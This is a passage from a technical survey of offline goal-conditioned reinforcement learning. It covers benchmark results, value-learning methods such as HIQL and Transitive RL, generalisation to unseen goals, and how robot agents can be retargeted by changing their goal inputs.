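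| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

No method does well on every task. All of them score near zero on tasks with three or four cubes, and none scores above 1% on the humanoid mazes when the input is a camera image. Park and colleagues estimate from easier versions of the tasks that the datasets for the hard ones are large enough to solve them.

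The quality of the recordings also affects the success rate. On the one-cube task, it fell from 99% to 6% when the scripted arm moved without random noise, because the recordings then covered too few situations.

### How well the methods stitch

The benchmark also measures stitching, which is combining parts of different recordings to reach a goal. In a second set of maze recordings, each trip covers at most four cells, so an agent may have to combine up to eight trips to reach its goal. In the large ant maze, HIQL's success rate fell from 91% with the standard recordings to 67% with the short ones. The success rate of contrastive RL, which takes its positive examples from single episodes, fell from 83% to 11%.

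Quasimetric RL should stitch well, because the triangle inequality lets it combine separate trips. When it had to stitch, its score with the point in the large maze fell only from 86% to 84%. In the giant maze it scored 50%, and the other five methods scored zero. But with the ant in the large maze, its score fell from 75% to 18%. The same geometry should apply to both bodies, so the problem is probably in learning accurate distances for a body with many joints, or in turning those distances into leg movements.

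All six methods almost always fail when they must stitch recordings together to reach a distant goal. With short recordings in the giant maze, none succeeded more than 2% of the time with the ant or 3% with the humanoid.

Another maze is the same size as the large one but has teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. Quasimetric RL, which treats a lucky outcome as a reliable route, scored 4% there with the point, compared with 86% in the large maze. Contrastive RL did best with the ant, at 53%.

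### Subgoals

*HIQL* (2023) splits the policy in two. The high-level policy takes the final goal and outputs a subgoal, a compressed description of a state k steps ahead. The low-level policy takes the subgoal and outputs actions. Both imitate the recordings, giving more weight to moves that raised the estimated value. The high-level weight is exp(α · [V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]), where α sets how strongly the policy favours good moves. The low-level weight has the same form, but uses one step's progress towards the subgoal.

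The earlier example shows why it helps to have a high-level policy pick subgoals. At distance 500, a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal and one that is no closer differ in value by 0.0019, about 28 times the difference between two neighbouring actions. With the same noise as before, the high-level policy would pick the better subgoal about 91% of the time instead of 52%. The low-level policy then has a target only 25 steps away, where one step changes the value by 0.0079, well above the noise.

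HIQL learns its values in almost the same way as GCIVL and differs mainly in having two policies instead of one, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of what the second policy adds. GCIVL scored 16% in the large ant maze and 0% in the giant one, while HIQL scored 91% and 65%. So the values contained much more useful information than a single policy could extract.

The gain doesn't carry over to every task. On the one-cube task, HIQL scored 15% and GCIVL 53% with exact state information, but HIQL scored 89% and GCIVL 60% with camera images. Park and colleagues suspect that the way HIQL compresses subgoals causes the reversal, since only the image version uses an extra training signal for that compression.

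### Shortening the chain of estimates

HIQL learns its values one step at a time, so errors still accumulate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tests whether enough data would solve this. Park and colleagues generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four OGBench tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were the giant humanoid maze, the two largest puzzles and a new task with eight cubes. The team also made the problem easier by giving the agent only the relevant part of the goal and dropping evaluation goals that might lie outside the data.

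Still, none of four standard methods without subgoals solved all four tasks. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew, and every method failed completely with eight cubes. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train, wasn't enough either. These methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons. Extra cubes and buttons make a task more complicated as well as longer, so the combination lock is better evidence that distance itself is a problem.

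The simplest remedy is to use multi-step returns, as the better version did on the combination lock. If each update adds an error of 0.0001, bootstrapping every 64 steps covers 512 steps in eight updates, and the error at that distance falls from 0.0099 to 0.0002. In the experiments, this substantially improved an actor-critic method on many of the tasks, with no other change to its training objective. However, it relies on the recorded behaviour being close to optimal over each short stretch.

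Adding subgoals to plain imitation helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight cubes. Park and colleagues then combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA:

1. An imitation policy proposes several subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead.
2. A value function, trained by bootstrapping over the same number of steps, scores each proposal, and the agent takes the best one.
3. A second imitation policy chooses the actions that lead to that subgoal.

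SHARSA, including a variant that also uses values to choose actions, was the only method with meaningful success on all four tasks. It didn't fully solve all of them, and more data didn't always improve its results.

### Dividing the trip in half

Transitive RL shortens the chain further by using the triangle inequality. Since V(s, g) = γ^d, adding distances is the same as multiplying values, so the inequality becomes

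V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

for any state w in between, with equality when w is on a shortest path. The method estimates the value of a long trip as the product of the values of two shorter ones. If w is always the midpoint, a trip of 512 steps needs only nine rounds, because 512 = 2⁹. Each product inherits errors from both halves, so the errors don't disappear. But with an error of 0.0001 per update, the total at 512 steps comes to about 0.0004, compared with 0.0099 for one-step updates.

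Kaelbling used this inequality in 1993, but according to Park and colleagues, later methods that updated values this way without a separate planner hadn't worked beyond simple two-dimensional problems. An algorithm that searches every state for the best w tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Transitive RL therefore considers only states that the recorded agent passed through between s and g. It picks one at random, which in the ideal case still keeps the number of rounds proportional to log T for a trip of T steps. It also gives more weight to short trips, since the estimates for long trips depend on them. Because s, w and g all come from one recording, the update doesn't join different recordings, so any stitching has to come from how the network generalises.

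Park and colleagues tested the method on the billion-step datasets from the horizon-reduction study. They compared it with one-step bootstrapping and with direct regression, which fits each value to the number of steps that the recorded agent took. Success rates are in per cent:

| Task | One-step bootstrapping | Direct regression | Contrastive RL | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 62 | 79 |
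| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 47 | 1 | 97 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 37 | 0 | 51 |

The maze results show the drawback of one-step updates but no benefit from dividing trips in half, since direct regression did just as well. Dividing trips did help on the puzzles. Bootstrapping over several steps could match Transitive RL, but only after the researchers tuned the number of steps separately for each task. Like quasimetric RL, Transitive RL produces overly optimistic estimates when outcomes are random.

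### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) trained contrastive RL networks with up to 1,024 layers on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, without rewards or demonstrations. Performance rose 2- to 50-fold, depending on the task. A fifty-fold gain is possible only where the shallow network almost never succeeded, so the largest gains don't necessarily mean high success rates. The deeper networks also learned qualitatively different behaviour.

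This seems to conflict with the horizon-reduction study, where much larger networks helped only a little. The difference may be that the networks in that study were trained with bootstrapping, which contrastive RL avoids. It may also be that the deep agents collected their own experience, so a better policy also produced better data. For the same reason, their results aren't directly comparable to OGBench scores.

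### Scores in 2026

Hierarchical survival value learning scored 81% with the humanoid in the giant maze, a real advance on a task that was nearly unsolved in 2024. Its developers list the same scores for the older methods as OGBench's table does for the standard recordings, so the comparison almost certainly uses the same data. Unlike Transitive RL's 79%, the result doesn't appear to depend on a thousand times more data.

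Comparing OGBench results across papers requires care, because some papers, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), use a version that fixes one goal and trains the agent on rewards for that goal. This is easier than learning to reach any goal.

Scores can also differ when the task is nominally the same. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists results for 13 methods on the large maze with the point agent. Averaged over the five goals, imitation scores 25%, GCIVL 48% and GCIQL 34%, close to the 29%, 45% and 34% in OGBench's 2024 table. But quasimetric RL scores 7%, compared with 86% in OGBench. The recordings appear to be the same, so the difference probably comes from the implementation or the way the goal is presented. The best method in the 2026 paper was imitation with a more flexible policy network, at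 71%, and the next best averaged 50%.

In the same comparison, none of the 13 methods scored above 9% on one goal in the large humanoid maze. Transitive RL scored 4%, even though it had reached 79% in the longer giant maze after training on a billion recorded steps. A single goal is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that methods that can cover long distances still need far more data than the standard datasets provide. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still concentrates on the large and giant mazes because their long distances make value learning hardest.

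## How well do these agents reach goals they never trained on?

Papers on goal-conditioned agents often claim that their agents can reach "unseen" goals. The word covers four different situations, and a method that works in one may fail completely in another.

Suppose a delivery robot's goals are positions in a 40-metre corridor. It has learned from recorded trips that together cover the whole corridor, but no trip was longer than 10 metres. The kitchen is at 0 metres, the lift at 10 and the printer at 16.

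| What is new | Example | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| A goal between trained ones | Training included goals at 12 and 13 metres, and the new goal is 12.5 | Similar actions for similar goals |
| A familiar place that is new as a goal | The robot has often passed the printer, but never on a trip that began at the kitchen | A way to combine what different trips show about the same place |
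| A goal farther away than any in training | The robot must go from the kitchen to the far end, 40 metres away | The same first step towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the route |
| A goal outside the region the data cover | The goal is at 45 metres, in an extension built after the recordings | A rule for how actions change with the goal, which still holds in the new region |

### A new goal between trained ones

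Neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a robot that can stop at 12 and 13 metres can usually stop at 12.5. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate demonstrations of five simulated tasks, including pushing and stacking cubes, in seven settings with 100 to 250 demonstrations each. Some of the test goals were new positions or orientations within the demonstrated range. A standard goal-conditioned policy with camera images as input succeeded on these goals 91% of the time, though only 60% on stacking. On a physical arm, the same kind of policy put a mug on a plate in 86% of 50 trials when the plate was inside the demonstrated region. Generalisation to new goals within the trained range is well established when goals are given as a few numbers.

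Generalization to new goals can fail when two goals have similar coordinates but need different actions. Suppose two desks stand on either side of a thin wall, in rooms whose doors open onto different parts of the corridor. Their positions differ by a few centimetres, but a robot has to drive 24 metres to get from one to the other, and from halfway between the two doors it has to turn in opposite directions to reach them. A policy that treats similar coordinates alike will confuse the desks.

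Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its temporal distances from all states instead of by its coordinates:

φ^∨(g) = [ d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g) ]

The distances from the kitchen, the lift and the printer might be (8, 14, 20) for one desk and (20, 10, 8) for the other, so the two goals no longer look alike. Park and colleagues call this list of distances the *dual* representation of the goal. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the list becomes a function that returns the distance from any given state to the goal.

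They prove that the list contains enough information to act optimally. To choose an action, the agent considers each state s′ that the action might lead to and looks up d(s′, g) in the list. The value of s′ for this goal is γ^d(s′, g), so the optimal action is the one with the highest average value. The agent never needs the goal's coordinates. They also prove that the list leaves out irrelevant detail. Two photographs of the same scene under different lighting have the same list, because they show the same underlying state and the distances to it don't depend on the lighting. This proof assumes that each image determines the underlying state, which isn't true if a box hides part of the scene.

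In a small Lights Out puzzle, Park and colleagues described the current board and the goal by listing each one's exact distances from 64 random boards. The agent learned much faster and solved the puzzle more often than it did with the raw button states. Each list identified its board uniquely, so it contained the same information as the button states, but in a form that made the policy easier to learn.

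Robots don't have exact distances, so the practical version trains a value network of the form ψ(s) · φ(g), the two-stream design of Schaul and colleagues, and gives φ(g) to a separate policy as its goal. Park and colleagues tested this on 20 OGBench tasks, 13 with exact states and 7 with camera images. The success rates below are averages in per cent:

| Tasks | Method that trains the policy | Raw goal | Dual goal |
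|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with exact states | GCIVL | 34 | 41 |
| 13 with exact states | Contrastive RL | 33 | 39 |
| 13 with exact states | Imitation | 20 | 23 |
| 7 with images | GCIVL | 38 | 30 |

The gains with exact states are moderate on average but large on some tasks. With contrastive RL, success at moving one cube rose from 20% to 60%. Success in the giant ant maze stayed at 0% with GCIVL and with imitation, and rose from 11% to 21% with contrastive RL.

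With images, the dual version did at least as well as raw goals on five of the seven tasks, but it scored 0% on two puzzles where raw goals scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced this to how the network combines images. With raw goals, it can stack the current image and the goal image and compare them pixel by pixel from the first layer, which a separate goal description prevents. GCIVL with raw goals also fell to 0% on the puzzles when the researchers made it process the two images separately.

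Most of these results measure ordinary performance, because the recordings cover the test goals. The only direct test of unfamiliar goals added random noise to the goals in three environments, and the dual version was more robust to that noise. The representation clearly affects how well a policy learns, but there is limited evidence that it helps with new goals.

### A familiar place that is new as a goal

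An agent can visit a place often without ever having had it as a goal, and the UVFA in the 2015 four-room test did badly on such goals. Hindsight relabelling mostly solves this problem by turning every state on a recorded trip into a goal for the steps before it. But it can only pair a state with goals reached later on the same trip. If one trip goes from the kitchen to the lift and another from the lift to the printer, relabelling never makes the printer a goal for a robot in the kitchen.

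Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, fill this gap with imagined goals. They train a model that takes a recorded state and action and generates a state the robot might be in at some random later time, if it went on behaving like the recorded robots in general. In symbols, the model M learns

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(· | s, a) + γ · E[ M(· | s′, a′) ]

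With probability 1 − γ, the generated state is the next one. Otherwise it comes from the model's own prediction at the next state s′ and action a′. This bootstrapping lets the model combine trips. From the second trip, it learns that a robot at the lift may soon be at the printer, and the updates pass that possibility back through the first trip to its start in the kitchen. The policy then trains by imitation on a mixture of real and generated goals, so it also learns to copy the recorded first step out of the kitchen when its goal is the printer.

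Bootstrapping over long distances accumulates errors, as it does in value learning. Lawson and colleagues therefore also train the model on real later states from the same trip, and bootstrap from a state several steps ahead instead of the next one.

On OGBench tasks that require stitching, the method had a higher average success rate than plain imitation: 79% versus 31% on navigation, 56% versus 29% with camera images, and 52% versus 13% on manipulation. The gains come only from changing the goals in the training data. However, the imagined goals reflect where the recorded robots tended to go. If hardly any of them went from the lift to the printer, the model will rarely generate the printer as a goal for a robot at the lift.

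So agents can reach familiar places from new starting points, but usually only if the method has an explicit way to connect separate recordings. Even then, they often fail.

### A goal farther away than any in training

Many of those test goals were also farther away than any recorded trip. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies distance separately. A policy has *horizon generalisation* if being optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart makes it optimal for pairs at any distance.

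They derive this from a property called *planning invariance*. A policy has it if it takes the same action towards a distant goal g as towards a waypoint w that a planner would choose on the way:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Suppose the delivery robot acts optimally for every goal within 10 metres, wherever it starts. For a goal 18 metres away, there is a waypoint 9 metres along the best route. The robot takes the best first step when the waypoint is its goal, and planning invariance means that it takes the same step towards the goal 18 metres away. The same argument applies after each step, until the goal is within 10 metres. The robot is therefore optimal for all goals within 20 metres. Repeating the argument from 20 metres extends this to 40, then 80, and so on.

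A policy that always moves so as to minimise a quasimetric distance has this property. Let d(s, a, g) be the distance to g if the agent first takes action a, and let a* be the best action for reaching w. The triangle inequality gives

d(s, a*, g) ≤ d(s, a*, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g)

The last step holds because w is on a shortest route. No action can bring the total below d(s, g), so a* is also a best action for reaching g.

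This argument uses the true distances. A network with a quasimetric structure also obeys the triangle inequality, but the inequality only sets an upper limit on its estimates. If the network estimates that the far end of the corridor is 15 metres from the kitchen when it is 40, no waypoint lies on a route that short, so the argument doesn't apply. The maximisation in quasimetric RL matters because it counters such underestimates.

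The theorem also assumes that the robot can reach nearby goals from every start. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unseen states, so the result covers new pairs of familiar places and does not apply to the extension at 45 metres.

#### How much success survives each doubling

Real policies aren't perfectly invariant, so their success rate drops each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. If a robot always succeeds within 10 metres and η is 0.8, it succeeds 80% of the time at 20 metres, 64% at 40 and 51% at 80. If η is 0.5, the figures are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

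They summarise this as the policy's *reach*, which adds up the success rates over all distances, in units of the training distance. In the worst case this is

1 + η·1 + η²·2 + η³·4 + …

Each term after the first two is 2η times the one before it, because the band of new distances doubles in width while the success rate is multiplied by η. At η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, hardly better than no generalisation. The reach is infinite when η is 0.5 or more. A policy with infinite reach can still be unreliable, because its success rate at any particular distance can be low.

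In a small maze, Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of start-goal pairs appeared together in any walk. One policy measured the distance between two places as the average number of steps the walks took between them. Another policy corrected these distances by replacing each one with the shortest combined distance through any waypoint, and repeating this until nothing changed. The corrected distances gave almost perfect horizon generalisation, and adding an explicit planner did not improve it.

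They then replaced the table of distances with neural networks. Contrastive RL with a straight-line distance between embeddings had an η of about 0.5, and CMD-1, a variant with a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. Planning invariance and horizon generalisation were correlated across the methods, except for a random policy. Waypoints make no difference to that policy because its actions don't depend on the goal, but it is bad at reaching nearby goals, so it has no short-range success to extend to distant goals.

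In the hardest tests, which used simulated bodies, Myers and colleagues trained a four-legged ant on goals at most 10 metres from its start and then tested it on more distant ones. The learning algorithm and the network's structure both affected how much of its success the ant kept, and no method generalised perfectly. In a winding ant maze and with a humanoid, the quasimetric version again kept more of its success than ordinary contrastive RL as distances doubled. This is consistent with the OGBench results, where quasimetric RL stitched well with a simple point and badly with an ant. The agents partly generalise to greater distances, and how well they do so depends heavily on how the network represents distance.

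#### Why training on distant goals is not a simple cure

Designers could instead include distant goals in training, for instance by relabelling with states from much later in each recording. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that this can make a policy worse even at reaching nearby goals.

In one experiment, an ideal planner always gave the policy a subgoal a fixed, short distance away on the best route. The tasks and subgoals stayed the same while the training goals varied. Policies that learned by imitation did much worse as their training goals became more distant. Policies that also used value estimates declined too, but less, by an amount that depended on the training objective.

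Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much information a goal gives about the next action. Suppose the corridor splits to pass on both sides of a staircase and then rejoins, and the recorded robots took each side equally often. If the relabelled goal is just past the split on the left, it shows that the robot turned left, which is one bit of information. If the goal is beyond the point where the paths rejoin, it gives no information about the turn. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this information never increases as the goal moves later in the recording. Paths can rejoin in many ways in tasks with several objects, since an arm can place three objects in up to six orders and end with the same arrangement.

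A policy trained mostly on uninformative goals may learn to largely ignore its goal input. Researchers tested this by measuring how much the policy's action changed after small changes to the goal and to the state. Training on more distant goals made the policy less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, for both nearby and distant goals. They then trained a policy on distant goals while making its sensitivities match those of a policy trained only on nearby goals. This significantly improved results across 16 environments, most of all in tasks with several objects.

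These findings suggest a limit on imagined goals too, because some of them are far away. But the findings don't necessarily conflict with the gains that Lawson and colleagues report. Zhou and colleagues found that policies could still do well when distant goals appeared in training with geometrically decreasing frequency, and the imagined goals follow a distribution of this kind. Training the policy on arbitrary states unrelated to the recorded trip consistently hurt every method.

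### A goal outside the region the data cover

No combination of recorded trips leads to the extension at 45 metres, so the robot has to extrapolate beyond the data, which most methods do badly. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark with 9 tasks whose goals followed the training distribution and 17 whose goals didn't. Weighted imitation, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones, generalised better than methods that learn deliberately low value estimates for actions outside the data.

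One way to help agents reach new goals is to build a known symmetry into the network. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated arm that trained on goals from one quarter of its workspace and was tested on goals from all of it. A version of contrastive RL designed so that rotating the scene rotates the action did better on the new goals than the ordinary version. But both did worse than when they trained on goals from the whole workspace, so the symmetry didn't fully make up for the missing data.

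#### Turning a new goal into a familiar difference

Designers often don't know the right rule in advance. Jung and colleagues build on *bilinear transduction*, a method that learns the rule from comparisons between demonstrations. It represents a new situation as a familiar one, called the *anchor*, plus a difference, called the *residual*. For the delivery robot, a goal at 45 metres is a recorded goal at 35 plus a difference of 10. The robot has never had a goal at 45, but it has seen goals at 35 and many pairs of goals 10 metres apart.

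The following table gives the distance that the robot has to drive from the kitchen. In this simple case, the distance is the same as the goal's position:

| Anchor | Difference 0 | Difference 5 | Difference 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 35 | 35 | 40 | ? |

This is the same kind of problem as filling in a missing entry in a table of states and goals. If each entry is the dot product of two numbers for its row and two for its column, the missing entry must be 45. For example, each row can have the numbers (anchor, 1) and each column the numbers (1, difference), which makes the missing entry 35 · 1 + 1 · 10 = 45. One network turns the anchor into its list of numbers, another does the same for the difference, and the prediction is the dot product of the two lists. Neither network receives an input outside its training range.

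A real policy may have several good movements to choose from. An arm can go round an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two would hit it. Jung and colleagues therefore use *flow matching*, which generates an action by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity until the noise becomes a plausible action. They make this velocity the dot product, so the policy can keep several distinct options for a new goal.

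Their method also has to choose good anchors. During training, it pairs each recorded moment with moments at a similar stage of other demonstrations and learns which pairings make the action easiest to predict. For a new goal, it looks for a demonstration whose goal differs from the new one by an amount it has seen in training, then picks a suitable moment from it as the anchor.

Jung and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the error on new goals is at most a constant times the training error. The two assumptions that matter most in practice are that the velocity has this simple dot-product structure and that the difference between a new goal and its anchor resembles differences between recorded goals. A goal at 90 metres violates the second, because even the nearest anchor, at 40, is 50 metres away, and no two recorded goals are that far apart.

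#### Results in simulation and on robots

In the simulated tasks, the training goals came from one part of the space and the new goals from another. In the pushing task, for instance, the training targets were all in the right half of a strip and the new targets in the left half. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the seven settings:

| Method | Demonstrated range, camera images | New region, camera images | New region, exact state |
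|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 91 | 30 | 43 |
| Flow policy with a built-in symmetry | 96 | 42 | 78 |
| Earlier bilinear method, one action per situation | 96 | 58 | 86 |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97 | 79 | 96 |

The four methods perform almost equally on goals from the demonstrated range but very differently on goals outside it, so a good score on familiar goals is weak evidence of success on new ones. A more powerful network reduced the standard policy's success rate in the new region from 30% to 20% but raised the bilinear policy's from 59% to 69%.

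Success rates also varied widely around the 79% average. With camera images, the bilinear policy moved a ball to targets in the new region 99% of the time when the ball always started in the same place, but only 54% of the time when its starting position varied. It stacked cubes successfully 48% of the time.

Jung and colleagues then tested a physical arm on two tasks. In one, it had to put a mug on a plate placed outside the region where people had demonstrated the task. In the other, it had to insert a pipette into a tube in a rack of 32 holes, after demonstrations for only 10 of the holes.

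| Method | Mug, 100 trials | Pipette, 110 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 18% | 18% |
| Earlier bilinear method | 45% | 34% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 51% | 50% |

The advantage over the standard policy is clear. The 6-point difference from the earlier bilinear method on the mug task is small enough to be chance, and the researchers trained only one network per method. Failures became more common as the plate moved farther from the demonstrated region.

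The standard policy often failed to pick up the mug or the pipette, even though both were in their usual places and the goal didn't matter yet. This suggests that an unfamiliar number in the goal input disrupts behaviour that shouldn't depend on it. Such a loss of skill differs from goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as an agent performing competently in unfamiliar conditions but pursuing an unintended goal.

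Bilinear Flow Policy needs compact goals, such as a position or an orientation. On the physical arm, software calculated the plate's position from a depth camera, so the difference between two goals could be found by subtraction. Subtracting one photograph from another doesn't give as useful a result, so the method can't yet help a robot that receives a photograph as its goal. Jung and colleagues leave image and language goals to future work.

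The learned rule also has to hold in the new region. The simulated tests moved only the goals and kept the same objects and physics. If the corridor's extension began with a locked door, a robot that added 10 metres to a familiar trip would run into the door. None of these experiments tests that kind of change.

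## How easily can a trained agent be redirected by changing its target?

An agent is *retargetable* if a user can direct it to a different outcome by changing the goal input, without retraining. This depends on whether the agent can reach the new target, whether the goal input can express it, and whether the network uses that input. A more abstract property with a similar name appears in arguments about power-seeking.

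The robot arm that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained to lift a box has a narrow goal input, three numbers for the desired position of the box. A user can make only some requests:

| Request | Can three coordinates express it? |
|---|---|
| Put the box 10 cm further left | Yes |
| Turn the box to face the other way | No, the goal doesn't include orientation |
| Move the gripper and leave the box alone | No, the goal is about the box |
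| Place the box within 1 cm of the target | No, the training reward fixed the tolerance at 7 cm |
| Move slowly, or keep away from a glass | No, the goal doesn't cover the manner of getting there |
| Lift the box and put it back | Only as two goals in a row, because the start already satisfies the final one |
| Allow for a heavier box | No, the weight belongs to the dynamics |

As a rule, a user can change whatever the designers supplied as an input and varied during training. Everything else is fixed in the network's weights. In training, a box 6 cm from the target earned the same reward as a box exactly on it, so the arm had no incentive to be more precise. If the designers had added the tolerance to the input as a fourth number and varied it between episodes, a user could ask for 1 cm, provided the arm had practised that. The same limit applies to other parts of the reward. In the pushing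 task, the designers penalised pressing the box into the table, and no choice of target removes that penalty.

The user can get around some of these limits by giving the agent several targets in turn. To steer the box past a glass, the user can first send it to a point beside the glass. But the arm's elbow may still hit the glass, and a person or a planning program has to choose the extra targets.

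Changing the kind of goal usually takes more training. NoMaD, a network that steers robots, receives a photograph of the destination. To give it two coordinates instead, *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer* (2026) replaced the part that processes the goal photograph and trained the network for another 20 passes through the paper's data. NoMaD can also explore with its goal hidden, but only because its designers built in that option.

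### Commands for posture and speed

Accepting more kinds of goals removes several of these restrictions. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot that accepts a target pose, a motion to follow or a reward function. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) had already done this for a simulated humanoid.

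The method converts every command into the same kind of list of numbers, z, which the policy π_z receives as its goal. It trains two networks, F and B, so that

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

Here M is the discounted number of visits to state s′ after action a, if the robot then follows π_z, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. The value of an action under any reward r is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up over all states:

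Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [ average of B(s′) · r(s′) over the training data ]

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the action, so the robot can use it as z, a description of the task. If the reward is 1 when the pelvis is low and 0 otherwise, z is proportional to the average of B over all the recorded states with a low pelvis. For a single target pose g, z is B(g). This is the successor-feature idea of Borsa and colleagues, except that the features are learned in training instead of chosen by hand.

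Users could therefore command speed, turning, wrist height and pelvis height without retraining, and could add two rewards together to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. But a list of fixed length can't describe every reward. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot's behaviour depends on the motions in its training data. In simulation, the average joint error was about a third higher for ten poses from a different motion collection than for poses from the training collection. The two sets of poses differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

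Changing the goal input z could even compensate for a change in the dynamics. The researchers fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and commanded it to stand on one leg. With the usual z for that pose, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. A search over many values of z in simulation found one that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights. Because the user's target had not changed, finding this z required both the search and a new reward for keeping the foot off the ground.

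### Same scene, different goal

A high success rate doesn't show that an agent can be redirected by changing its target. Suppose a kitchen robot receives a picture of where a cup should end up. In all its training and test scenes, dirty cups belong in the sink and clean ones in the cupboard. The robot could ignore the picture and succeed every time by checking whether the cup is dirty.

A simple test can detect this by holding the state fixed, changing only the goal, and measuring whether the outcome changes as it should. Here are invented results for two robots, with 20 runs per command, all starting with the same dirty cup in the same place.

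| Robot | Command | Cup in sink | Cup in cupboard | Cup dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sink | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| A | cupboard | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| B | sink | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| B | cupboard | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both robots succeed in 21 of 40 runs, but changing the command from cupboard to sink raises the share of cups in the sink from 75% to 90% for robot A and from 0% to 55% for robot B. Robot B is clumsy but follows the command, so it is more retargetable than robot A, which handles cups well but mostly ignores its goal. The increase in each robot's share is a crude version of what Modirshanechi and colleagues call goal sensitivity.

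The test should also check that a new goal doesn't disrupt unrelated skills, as it did in the standard policy of Jung and colleagues.

### What goes wrong with pictures

Someone has to supply the goal picture, and it records things the user doesn't care about, such as the light and the position of every chair in view. Another scene can look almost the same and still not be what the user wants.

Robots that navigate by photograph have all of these problems. The best-known networks, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, learned by imitating recorded driving. They receive the current and recent camera views and a photograph of the destination. If the destination is out of sight, a person first drives the robot along the route while it stores pictures. The robot then aims for the next picture on the route, so the user has to supply a series of pictures instead of one.

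Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested five such networks on two robots in five places. One task was a 28-metre loop through an office. In another, the robot had to leave a room and go through the third door on its left, a route of 20 metres. The distances below are how much of the route remained at the end, on average:

| Network | Office: runs with a collision | Office: distance left | Doors: runs in which it signalled arrival | Doors: distance left |
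|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 5 of 10 | 9.5 m | 2 of 3 | 0.9 m |
| ViNT | 1 of 10 | 3.5 m | 2 of 5 | 3.1 m |
| NoMaD | 2 of 10 | 7.2 m | 5 of 5 | 8.0 m |
| NaviBridger | 9 of 10 | 17.2 m | 3 of 5 | 11.2 m |
| CrossFormer | not tested | not tested | 5 of 5 | 10.6 m |

NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in every door run but were 8 to 11 metres short on average. The researchers attribute such errors to doorways that look alike. GNM, the oldest and simplest of these networks, came closest to the right door, though in only three runs.

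Another test added blur or sun flare to the stored pictures of a short corridor but left the live camera images unchanged. GNM recognised the destination in all 3 ordinary runs but in only 3 of 6 with altered pictures. ViNT recognised it in 5 of 6 with altered pictures. Both still finished close to the destination on average, so the changes seem to have affected recognition more than steering.

*CostNav* (2025) reports much worse results for delivery runs. GNM met the service requirements 0% of the time, NoMaD 1% and ViNT 10%. When a robot leaves the recorded route to avoid a pedestrian, its view stops resembling the stored pictures, and it can't find its way back. According to *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), such networks often still need further adaptation for a particular place.

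*VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) got better results by separating recognition from movement. One network learned from about 3,000 hours of video to estimate the number of steps between the current view and the goal picture. A separate policy learned in a simulator to move so as to reduce a given distance. The policy's only information about the goal picture is the network's estimate, a single number.

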